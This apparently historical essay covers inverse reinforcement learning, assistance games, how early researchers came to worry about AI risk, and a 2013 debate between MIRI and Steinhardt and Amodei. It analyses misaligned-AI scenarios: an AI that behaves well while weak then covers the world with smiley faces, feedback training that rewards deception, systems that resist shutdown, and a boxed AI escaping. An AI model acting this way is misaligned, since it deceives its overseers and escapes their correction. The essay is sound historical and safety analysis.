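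Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates. The program searches for a reward that makes the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible, subject to a fixed limit on the size of rewards and a penalty for large ones. In the example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is light, the program picks −1 for the sitting room and 1 for the kitchen. That is a reasonable guess, but the person has done nothing to show that they dislike the sitting room.

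### Why the ambiguity matters for AI risk

Russell argued in 2014 that an incomplete objective can do great harm. An obvious remedy is to have machines learn objectives from people rather than to write them by hand. One obstacle is degeneracy, which means that behaviour alone does not determine the objective.

The harm appears when the machine has options that the person never had. Suppose a robot can also take the person to a garden worth 0 to them. They would be better off there if the two rooms are worth −10 and −9, but worse off if the rooms are worth 9 and 10. The person behaves the same way in both cases while confined to the house, so a robot that has only watched them there cannot tell whether to take them to the garden.

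*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program could perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovered that reward. This is useful for tasks such as flying a helicopter, where a program that began by trying random actions would crash. Not knowing the true reward does little damage as long as the machine does roughly what the expert did in roughly the same conditions, which may explain why people could work on inverse reinforcement learning for years without finding it alarming. Worries about advanced AI mostly concern machines that do things no expert has demonstrated.

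The method also assumed that the agent acts optimally, but people don't. If someone goes to the kitchen out of habit, the program will infer that they prefer to be there. Ng and Russell listed this among the problems for later research. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and his colleagues published a widely used response, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person as a "noisy" expert. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better courses of action but may choose worse ones, so a single mistake has less effect on what the program infers.

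### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell's group connected the method to AI risk in a June 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* opened with Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the long-term importance of the problem.

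"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two flaws in the simple plan of having a robot infer a person's reward and then adopt it. The first is that a robot that watched someone in the morning would learn that coffee is rewarding and want coffee itself, which nobody wants. The remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the standard method assumes the person does the task efficiently while the robot watches, and watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare beans are, and if it asked what the buttons do.

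"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ at the start. The robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates as it watches the human act. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour separately.

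One of the paper's examples uses staples and paperclips, the product in Bostrom's thought experiment. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who acted only for immediate reward would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was somewhere below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. The paper uses this game to prove that an efficient demonstration is not always the best one, which means that the standard method's central assumption can fail when people know a robot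 is learning from them.

They also tested the idea in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each trial, and the robot then acted alone from a random square. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose its route partly to inform the robot also visited the other rewarding area. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the informative demonstrations did better on all three of the paper's measures. In a follow-up test, the robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfectly so.

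The general version of such a game is extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that theirs is easier, because the robot can act on its current probabilities for θ without remembering the full history. But the proof depends on being able to program both players to follow a joint plan, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". They considered only one human and left groups of people with competing aims to later work. The robot also cannot learn the right value of θ unless that value is among the possibilities it starts with.

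The paper was a technical version of Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design*, a later paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, again including Abbeel and Russell, applied similar reasoning to objectives written down by a designer. The machine treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant in the setting they wrote it for, and plans cautiously in other settings.

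### Where the programme stands

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. For years they could solve only small ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested a faster algorithm on a cooking task in which a robot had to work out which recipe a person was making. In tests with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the cooperative approach outperformed ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers still considered themselves "far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

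The largest step since then came from Berkeley, where Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player construct a house without knowing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80% and the player needed 158 actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm contributed almost nothing. The new assistant also reduced the number of actions real players needed, and it could learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

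Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, also asked why assistance games remained "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants". They gave two reasons. Planning under uncertainty about the goal looked computationally hopeless, and a robot needs an accurate model of how people behave, which is difficult to build. Developers mainly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes it towards the highly rated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this method rewards deception, because people can be fooled. They were promoting assistance games as an alternative, but their account of how little the method had been used does not favour it.

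*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, gave the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play a repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee applies only when the person's preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, so it does not cover an assistant that changes what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that even improved exact planning methods are too slow for a robot to use while working. After ten years, the programme has a firmer theory and a good demonstration in a game,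 but it has not shown that the approach can control a highly capable general system.

### Russell, Ng, Abbeel and Ziebart

If work on inverse reinforcement learning had led people to worry about AI risk, its other pioneers should have shown some sign of concern between 2013 and 2015. Ng is the clearest example of one who did not. By then he had taught at Stanford, worked on AI at Google and become chief scientist of Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview that Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said the problem might be serious in hundreds of years, but that it was not productive to work on it yet.

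Ng saw no realistic path from the software that he and others were building to software that turned evil, and he said most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to conscious machines. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text in English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He was more worried about jobs, and had also said so at a deep learning summit in San Francisco, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). He had not changed his mind a year later, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him making the Mars comparison again.

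Much of this does not apply to Russell's argument, which requires only a wrong objective, not malice or consciousness. Ng himself had helped to show how hard it is to recover the right objective from behaviour. He also applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" in a Quora answer, reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, so he was at least aware of the idea of a machine far cleverer than people. His objection about timing does bear on Russell's argument, because if such machines are centuries away and will run on unknown algorithms, there may be little anyone can usefully do about them yet.

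Members of the AI risk community discussed the remark on LessWrong, under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"). One commenter complained that Ng had assumed what he needed to show by picking an analogy in which early work would obviously be pointless. The discussion also covered the views of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who reportedly thought people should talk about the issue but not yet act on it. Some of the community evidently followed what leading machine learning researchers thought, though reading their interviews is a weak form of contact.

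Abbeel's case is less clear, because he seems to have made no public statement about catastrophic risk from 2013 to 2015. He had written the 2004 paper with Ng, and by 2016 he was working with Hadfield-Menell and Russell on a paper that presented the same line of research as an answer to a long-term danger. He evidently thought the problem worth studying. But the 2016 paper also gave practical reasons for studying it, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants, and Abbeel may not have shared every motive in its introduction.

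Ziebart seems to have made no such statement either, but he did take part in the Future of Life Institute's research programme. The institute interviewed him for a series on the programme's grants (*How AI Handles Uncertainty*, undated). Ziebart, a professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago, was concerned that machine learning systems are overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. An image detector trained on clear daytime pictures might be right 80% of the time by day and 40% on a rainy night, yet report the same confidence in both. He wanted such systems to recognise their uncertainty and ask for more information, which is similar to what Russell wanted. But Ziebart's examples concern uncertainty about what is on the road, while Russell's concern what people want, and the interview does not mention catastrophe.

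We can infer little about Ziebart's views on catastrophe from the grant, because the Future of Life Institute supported a wide range of work. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists projects including a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work, and research on software that writes programs from a user's examples. A researcher could accept this money because they cared about reliable software.

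### What so small a comparison can show

All four men knew the method well, but only Russell is on record as having come to worry about AI risk by 2015. Knowing the method was therefore not enough to make someone worry. It wasn't necessary either, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the case for AI risk without having worked on the method.

Exposure to the community's arguments does not clearly explain the difference between Russell and Ng. Russell had cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro in 2009, but by February 2015 Ng had also heard that AI might be catastrophic, when an interviewer raised the warnings of Musk and Hawking. Amodei, who had already debated the subject with Yudkowsky, was also at Baidu later that year, but it is unknown whether he and Ng discussed it, or whether Ng had read Omohundro or Bostrom. Hearing a popular version of the argument did not persuade Ng, and these sources do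 not show whether a careful version would have.

Russell and Ng also differed in other ways that could explain their different views of AI risk. Russell had spent two decades writing a textbook that required him to survey the whole field and its possible consequences, while Ng had moved into industry and was building products. They disagreed about how soon human-level AI might arrive, and they may also have disagreed about whether there was any useful work to do. Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Sixteen months later, Russell's group published a research programme based on the method he and Ng had developed. The programme gave researchers definite problems to solve, though whether that work will help with a superintelligent machine is still uncertain.

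The four cases are also not independent, since Ng wrote papers with both Russell and Abbeel, and Abbeel later worked with Russell. The four also leave out other early contributors, such as Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who published a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. With so few people, and no public statement from two of them, the comparison cannot separate the effect of technical background from the effect of exposure to the argument.

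Ng had as much relevant expertise as almost anyone, yet he rejected the concern. His case weakens one form of the outsider reading, the idea that expertise in machine learning was enough to lead people to the concern without the community's help. This does little to support the engagement reading, because nothing suggests that the community's writings persuaded Abbeel or Ziebart. Abbeel's known link with the subject came through Russell, and Ziebart's came through a grant programme that was open to people who had never worried about catastrophe.

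## Did the graduate students learn of AI risk before or after they entered machine learning?

Most of the students whose early histories are on record came across the argument for AI risk before they entered machine learning. David Krueger says he was already worried when he joined a deep learning group in 2013. Jacob Steinhardt had read arguments on both sides when he decided in 2011 to study machine learning. Owain Evans and Dario Amodei hosted a meetup for readers of the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and Paul Christiano was working with MIRI years before he joined an AI company. Russell is the only one in the group who clearly took up the concern after entering the field.

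### Why the order matters

If ten students already worried about AI risk join a department of a hundred researchers who have never thought about it, the share of worried researchers rises from zero to about 9%, although nobody has changed their mind. If ten of the original hundred had come to worry instead, the share would be about the same, but people who knew the field and had no earlier reason to agree would have found the argument persuasive. Counting worried researchers doesn't distinguish these two cases.

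Entrants can still be evidence of contact, because they may bring the AI risk community's ideas to laboratory colleagues who would not otherwise hear them, but this depends on where their concern came from. A student who became worried by reading science fiction and then took up machine learning is also an entrant, and the community deserves no credit for that, so the source of each student's concern matters as much as its date.

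The later views of students who entered machine learning already worried about AI risk are also informative. Those who stayed worried after years of study had a good chance to find any flaws in the argument. Their continued worry is weaker evidence than someone becoming worried after entering the field, because people tend to hold on to beliefs that decided their careers. Students who stopped worrying also have little reason to write about it.

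### David Krueger

Krueger thought AI was science fiction until he started at Reed College in 2007. There, the student who admired Ray Kurzweil convinced him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. He took every related course he could find, though Reed had no computer science department at the time. Halfway through his degree he was excited to hear about machine learning, since programming intelligent behaviour by hand seemed hopeless, but he found it was "glorified statistics". He concluded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that it probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime.

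In those years Krueger worried as much about society as about machines. Technology had not brought the 15-hour working weeks people had expected, and some people were still starving in a world that produced enough for everyone. He blamed competition. He imagined a future in which cheap algorithms that understood nothing decided who got a job or a place at a good school, and anyone who wasn't rich had to live with their mistakes. In the longer run, he thought, competition might drive people to replace themselves with AI bit by bit. He also knew of the online arguments about superintelligence, which never quite convinced him that such a machine would necessarily want to take over. But he saw plenty of reasons why people might build one that did, through recklessness or negligence.

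By late 2012 Krueger was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects, from physics to sociology. He had picked out about a dozen online courses, more or less at random, and settled on Geoffrey Hinton's without knowing who Hinton was. In one demonstration from the course, a neural network generated text one character at a time. The text rambled but contained plausible made-up words, and these impressed him even more than the image recognition results. Within an afternoon he decided that he had to join a deep learning group.

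On this account Krueger is an entrant, because he was worried before he entered the field. But the technical evidence also mattered a great deal, because Hinton's lectures had brought Krueger's estimate for human-level AI forward to within his own lifetime. The AI risk community seems to have been a minor influence. An admirer of Kurzweil introduced him to the subject, he came to fear competition on his own, and he describes the online arguments as similar to what he already thought. His case is therefore better evidence that worried people went into machine learning than that the community sent them there.

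Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree. One of his supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, who with Hinton and Yann LeCun was among the best-known figures in deep learning. Krueger expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He told Canada's parliament that he had hoped they had good reasons. He found that they hadn't thought about it, with a few alarming exceptions who welcomed the idea of AI replacing humanity.

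Krueger kept a low profile at first. The earliest conversation he remembers was over drinks, when a labmate asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and that what came next was hard to predict. He explained that such a machine would probably want to spread through the universe as fast as possible, and could turn the Earth's matter, including its inhabitants, into something more useful to it. His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy, and seemed surprised that he had views on the question.

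### The Montreal email thread

The argument in Montreal became much more serious after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the press, and he thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns, then sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

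Krueger replied at once with an email that he reproduces in his memoir. He mentions Musk's $10 million in it, so he wrote it in January 2015 or later. He said he agreed more with the "alarmists", though not entirely. He thought the research priorities document that accompanied the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, because its authors wanted wide support. He also thought it showed how little anyone understood about almost every topic relevant to the risk, so he wanted researchers to refocus radically on these topics rather than simply do more research.

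He thought political change was an even bigger priority, because many countries, companies and individuals would gain more in the short run from using powerful AI than they expected to lose from its long-term risks. He expected competition to push them to use it. He suggested, with a smiley, starting with world peace and the basic means of survival for everyone.

Krueger also pointed his colleagues to a darker passage that the article had left out. The passage made the point Russell had credited to Omohundro, that a capable system will tend to keep itself running, and called systems without this tendency "corrigible". Krueger looked up the cited paper, written mainly by MIRI researchers, and quoted its conclusion that no proposal had yet solved even a simple version of the problem. He added that nobody had proved an AI would seek power and survival by default.

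The thread ran to 66 replies, with 21 from Krueger, 11 from Bengio, his supervisor, and 34 from other people. Krueger's clearest memory of the in-person conversations at the time is of Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. By about 2016, he says, Bengio had come to accept that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, but thought there were more pressing problems. Bengio later became a prominent advocate of addressing these risks. Krueger doesn't claim to have changed Bengio's mind, and Bengio had other reasons to change it in the intervening years, especially the progress of large language models.

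In Krueger's case, the email is the best evidence for the engagement reading, because in it he brought MIRI's research to the attention of one of the world's leading deep learning groups while he was a student. He also recommended a series of interviews with AI researchers on LessWrong's wiki, which he said he had found recently. This suggests that he had not followed the site closely before, which fits his description of the community as something he knew about from a distance.

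He did not share all of the community's views. In a later interview, when he was an assistant professor at Cambridge, he said that people concerned with existential safety and machine learning researchers did not understand or appreciate each other's perspectives. He also disagreed with a kind of story he associated with LessWrong, in which an AI allowed to answer only one yes-or-no question a day still works out what the outside world is like and escapes.

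Krueger also says that researchers around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", their term for approaches that came before modern machine learning. This was unfair, since Russell had helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning. But because they saw him this way, his conversion does not show that the field was persuaded, at least in Montreal.

### Jacob Steinhardt

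Steinhardt described his route in *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, a podcast interview that the AI research company Imbue published in June 2021. He began his undergraduate degree intending to become a mathematics professor and work on graph theory. He spent his first summer on a mathematics research programme, where he enjoyed the work but wondered how it would affect the world. Many of the other students there were more socially conscious than he was, and they made him think about his place in society.

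Steinhardt then took classes in economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human thought with computer models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), taught one of them. Steinhardt also entered a competition to build a robot that could pick up balls and put them in bins without human control. His team gave the robot giant wheels so that it could roll over obstacles, but small amounts of friction stopped it from moving. He came to think that robotics relied too much on designing everything by hand, and that both robotics and cognitive science lacked foundations that machine learning might supply.

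He also went to graduate school in machine learning partly to understand how AI would affect the world. In 2011 he thought AI would have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years, since anything smarter than humans was bound to be very important. He had read arguments that it could be very risky and others that it would be one of the best technologies ever. He "wasn't really sure what to think", but it seemed important to resolve the question.

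Steinhardt was undecided rather than worried, so he isn't strictly an entrant. He isn't a convert in the usual sense either, because he had read the argument before he entered the field and it influenced his choice. He doesn't say in the interview who wrote the arguments he read, but the AI risk community is a likely source because it was producing much of the writing on the subject in 2011.

His first research as a graduate student came from cognitive science rather than concern about risk. He studied how a system with limited computing power should reason when it cannot check every possibility. A translation program, for example, cannot compare all the sentences it might produce. He gradually moved towards topics chosen with AI risk in mind. He first tried to state formally what a program is supposed to do and, when that proved too hard, studied how learning systems fail in unfamiliar conditions.

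In the same interview, Steinhardt said machines may struggle to do what people want because people may not be able to keep correcting a system's idea of their wants when conditions change. This is especially likely if the system is smarter than they are or acts too fast for them to check. A system that makes predictions about the world, by contrast, keeps receiving new observations that correct its mistakes. He did not accept the common argument that machines will struggle because human wants are complicated. The world is complicated too, he said, and machine learning copes with that by training on data, so in principle a system could learn human wants in the same way.

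Steinhardt developed this argument about training data and feedback while working in machine learning, which suggests that the field gave him firmer reasons for a concern he had only been considering when he arrived. He is therefore the closest of these students to being a convert. His long conversation with Yudkowsky shows that by October 2013 he was already arguing with MIRI about how to approach the problem.

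### Owain Evans and Dario Amodei

The earliest document about any of the students is a notice, posted on 16 November 2008, for a meetup at MIT for readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was then writing. The hosts were Evans, a graduate student at MIT, Amodei, a graduate student at Princeton, and Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute. GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong's posts, lists the notice under Yudkowsky's name because he posted it on Evans's behalf.

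Evans had started his doctorate in philosophy that same year. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), his supervisors were the philosopher of science Roger White and the machine learning researcher Vikash Mansinghka. A paper he wrote with Tenenbaum and four others, on how people infer whether someone is trying to help or hinder another person, appeared at the main machine learning conference in 2009. He joined an MIT project on probabilistic computing as a research assistant in 2013, and in 2014 he gave introductory talks on its software to the machine learning groups at Oxford and Cambridge. He became a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2015.

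Evans thus did not enter machine learning at a single moment, but even the earliest plausible date, that of the 2009 paper, is after the meetup. His 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, is about how to learn what people want from their choices when they have false beliefs or make plans they won't stick to. This is close to the problem Ng and Russell left open in 2000. The thesis abstract covers economics, cognitive science and inverse reinforcement learning, but not AI risk, and many researchers study preferences for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

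The direct evidence about Evans's motives is second-hand. In a footnote to his memoir, Krueger writes that he used to think he was the first person to go into AI largely out of worry about extinction, until he found that Evans "beat me to it by a couple years". Krueger was in a position to know, since Evans had supervised him on an internship and they wrote a paper together in 2016. Given this footnote and the meetup, Evans probably went into AI because he was worried about its risks, and he had a much closer link to the AI risk community than Krueger had.

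The notice also shows that Amodei had links with the community almost five years before his debate with Yudkowsky. He was still a biophysicist at the time of the debate and was working on machine learning at Baidu by 2015, so he knew the argument for AI risk before he went to work in the field. His opinion of the argument in 2008 is unknown, as the blog covered many subjects and someone could host a meetup without worrying about AI. The debate doesn't establish why he changed fields either.

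Besides the AI risk community, Steinhardt and Evans also had Tenenbaum in common. Steinhardt took a class with him and Evans wrote papers with him, so both encountered research that treats the human mind as something a computer can model. Such research could make human-level AI seem possible, and make it seem natural to ask what a machine would want, without Yudkowsky's influence. The engagement reading would be stronger if Evans or Steinhardt had named the writings that influenced him.

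### Paul Christiano

Christiano was studying theoretical computer science when a workshop in November 2012 led to his first work with MIRI. He was still in the Theory of Computing Group at Berkeley when a research analyst at Open Philanthropy interviewed him for *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015*. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 (Filan 2021) and then went to OpenAI to work on alignment.

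In the 2015 interview, Christiano, who was still a student, discussed whether people worried about AI should fund research that might also speed up AI progress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he believed that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. But he was highly uncertain about the overall effect, because other considerations favored faster progress, such as the chance that AI would help with other threats to humanity's survival. His reasoning suggests that he had accepted some time earlier that AI might be catastrophic and was now considering what to do about it.

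Christiano's classification depends on what counts as machine learning. If he entered the field when he went to OpenAI, he is an entrant, because he had been working on AI risk for about five years by then. If learning theory counts as machine learning, his classification is uncertain, because it is not known whether he took up AI risk or learning theory first. Either way, his case is poor evidence that the community had persuaded people who build learning systems, but much better evidence that it had persuaded a talented mathematician to work on its problems.

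### The students sorted

The table lists when each person entered machine learning and the earliest dated sign of their interest in AI risk. Taking part in a meeting or workshop counts as interest, even though it may not mean the person was worried.

| Person | Earliest sign of interest in AI risk | Entry into machine learning | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Before 2013, by his later account | 2013, Montreal | Entrant |
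| Jacob Steinhardt | By 2011, by his later account | Chose it for graduate school in 2011 | Neither: interested but undecided when he entered |
| Owain Evans | Meetup in November 2008 | Between 2009 and 2013 | Probably an entrant |
| Dario Amodei | Meetup in November 2008 | Between late 2013 and 2015 | Probably an entrant |
| Paul Christiano | MIRI workshop in November 2012 | 2017, or earlier if learning theory counts | Entrant on the later date, otherwise not known |
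| Viktoriya Krakovna and Nick Hay | Conference in January 2015 | Not known | Not known |
| Jan Leike and Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Papers in 2016 | Not known | Not known |

Conference lists and joint papers cannot settle the last two rows, because they show who worked on the subject but not how those people came to it. Leike wrote the 2016 paper with Krueger and Evans, and the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* lists another paper he wrote with Christiano and Amodei. Hadfield-Menell was the lead author of the first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell co-wrote, so he may have learned of the concern from Russell, who was himself a convert.

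This evidence suggests that the AI risk community was better at interesting students who then went into machine learning than at persuading people already in the field. Christiano gave a reason when he told TIME that in 2012 people would think about alignment only if they were "really obsessed with humanity's long-term future" or unusually excited about AI. Few established researchers were obsessed with the long-term future, and those who were unusually excited about AI had careers that depended on people welcoming the technology.

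The list may also omit people who became concerned about AI risk after entering machine learning. Krueger told parliament that for most of his time in the field the risk of extinction was taboo, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. A doctoral student who became quietly worried in 2014 and kept working on computer vision would have left no record of that concern. The table includes only people who spoke up, and those who had entered the field because of AI risk had more reason to do so than those who had just begun to wonder about it.

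People close to the community later tried to recruit students into the field. The Future of Life Institute published a proposal for a summer programme for exceptionally gifted school students, such as International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. It would teach them about AI, correcting errors in their own thinking, and careers that do a lot of good, with AI safety research as a primary consideration. Such recruits would be evidence that people concerned about AI risk were engaging with machine learning, but not that researchers in the field agreed with them. Krueger and Steinhardt do not mention attending any such programme.

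### How reliable are the memories?

Much of this sorting rests on what people said years later, and such recollections can get the order of events wrong. In the first instalment of his memoir, Krueger remembered Russell starting to speak publicly about AI risk around the time *Superintelligence* came out, and implied that this was after the book. He corrected himself in the second instalment, having learned from a list of Russell's articles and interviews that Russell began with the Beijing panel of August 2013, almost a year before the book. The mistake doesn't undermine his main story.

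The same kind of error about Krueger's own history would matter much more. He took Hinton's course in late 2012 and was in Montreal the next year. If he remembers his fear of extinction as starting a year or two earlier than it did, he became worried when he was already among deep learning researchers. His account makes this unlikely, because he traces his interest to 2007 and remembers wondering before he arrived what the experts would say. But no document from before 2013 confirms his account.

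Krueger's other statements show that he was giving the same account some years before the memoir, but they don't independently confirm it. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his time at Cambridge, he wrote that he got into AI because he worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk.

The email of early 2015 is more useful. In it he named competition as the main obstacle and doubted that machines would seek power by default. The memoir attributes the same two views to his student days, so it is probably a fair guide to what he believed, even if some of its dates are uncertain.

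Motives can also affect a memory. When Krueger joined the field, saying that AI might kill everyone made him look foolish. By the time of the memoir, many leading researchers agreed with him, and having been early was something to be proud of. Steinhardt was also speaking ten years after the event, but he described himself as unsure, which someone trying to look farsighted would not invent. The notice about the 2008 meetup avoids these problems of memory and motive, but it shows only that Evans and Amodei planned to attend, not what they believed.

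Krueger says that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he was worried about extinction. But Steinhardt chose machine learning partly because of AI risk, more than a year before Krueger saw Hinton's lectures. Krueger's claim still holds if "largely" and "worried" exclude someone who had several reasons and had not made up his mind. Amodei and Christiano might also have a claim, depending on when and why they entered the field. Krueger believed for years that he had been the first, which suggests that he knew little about the others when he set out for Montreal.

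## What happened when Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei questioned MIRI's approach?

MIRI listened to Steinhardt and Amodei, argued with them at length and published the argument, but its main line of research was the same three years later. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met them on 27 October 2013. The fifth participant was Holden Karnofsky, who co-led GiveWell. Steinhardt met Muehlhauser again in January 2014.

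Karnofsky called the first meeting. According to MIRI's edited transcript, he began by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy but didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with AI safety and he did not expect this to change, so MIRI would gather people who could solve the theoretical problems and find the money to pay them. He had little hope for a plan to hand the results to a careless project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world. He said the people building the AI would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

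Muehlhauser then said that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers want guarantees about how it will behave and so choose a different design from the one that takes least effort. MIRI chose to work on something else even though Muehlhauser, its director, expected machine learning to be the quickest route, which fits the defence that MIRI made a judgement about machine learning rather than ignoring it.

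Steinhardt began with three objections. He doubted that AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He was not sure that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best skills for the work. And he was not convinced that safety had to be built into a system from the start. He thought that the more safety research people did, the later they could add the results to a system.

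### What a thousand successful tests show

In the summary of twelve disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript, Steinhardt first argues that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, while logical methods are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee to do exactly what it promised and no more. For example, after 1,000 independent draws from a barrel whose distribution stays the same, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure.

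His figure agrees with a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every draw fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and that at the start all values of *p* from 0 to 1 seem equally likely. After *n* draws without a failure, the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which makes high failure rates very unlikely. The chance that the next draw fails is the average of *p* under this density:

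∫₀¹ *p*(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

For 1,000 draws this is 1 in 1,002, or just under 0.1%. Yudkowsky wanted confidence closer to 99.99999%, which by the same rule would take 9,999,998 draws without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the next draw comes from the same barrel. Suppose instead that a system has passed 1,000 tests, but there is a 10% chance that its next task differs from all of them in some way that matters. If *q* is the chance that it fails a task of the new kind, its overall chance of failure is

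0.9 × 1/1,002 + 0.1 × *q*

The tests included no tasks of the new kind, so they give no information about *q*, and the total could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.1%. Running a million tests would bring the lower figure close to zero, but the upper one would still be about 10%. Yudkowsky thought becoming superintelligent would change many things about a system's situation that its builders had never been able to vary. If he was right, the next task is certain to be of the new kind, and the total is *q*.

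Yudkowsky's example was an AI that has made people happy in each of 10,000 trials, but whose actual goal is smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, but once it is powerful enough it can cover the world with smiley faces. Steinhardt thought such an AI would be extraordinarily dysfunctional. Amodei pointed out that it would need a detailed model of people to make them smile, and found it odd that anyone would give a system like that such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had chosen the goal. The AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face, but its programmers had only its record of good behaviour to judge it by, and they had misread that record.

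Steinhardt had another answer that did not depend on the programmers' intentions. The world changes all the time, he said, so a system that failed whenever something changed would not last long enough to become dangerous. Its builders would have to make it robust along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that the early and late versions of the problem were similar at a deep level, and said this was why there was any hope at all. But he expected too much to change between them for success with the early version to carry over to the late one.

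### Where Yudkowsky wanted proof

Amodei suggested that Yudkowsky wanted to address the difficulty with more formal proof and Steinhardt with more statistics. Steinhardt agreed with this description, but Yudkowsky agreed only in part. He said that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was a bad fit for the outside world, where a machine would have to reason with probabilities. He wanted proofs about the machine's own reasoning, especially about the step where it rewrites its own code.

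His reason was that errors in that step add up. If every rewrite had an independent 1-in-1,002 chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance of the goals surviving 1,000 rewrites would be (1,001/1,002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof that held for every rewrite would avoid this accumulated risk. The argument depends on the premise that a dangerous AI will rewrite itself many times, and Steinhardt regarded self-modification as just one useful way of thinking about AI.

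### Guarantees that do not need the barrel

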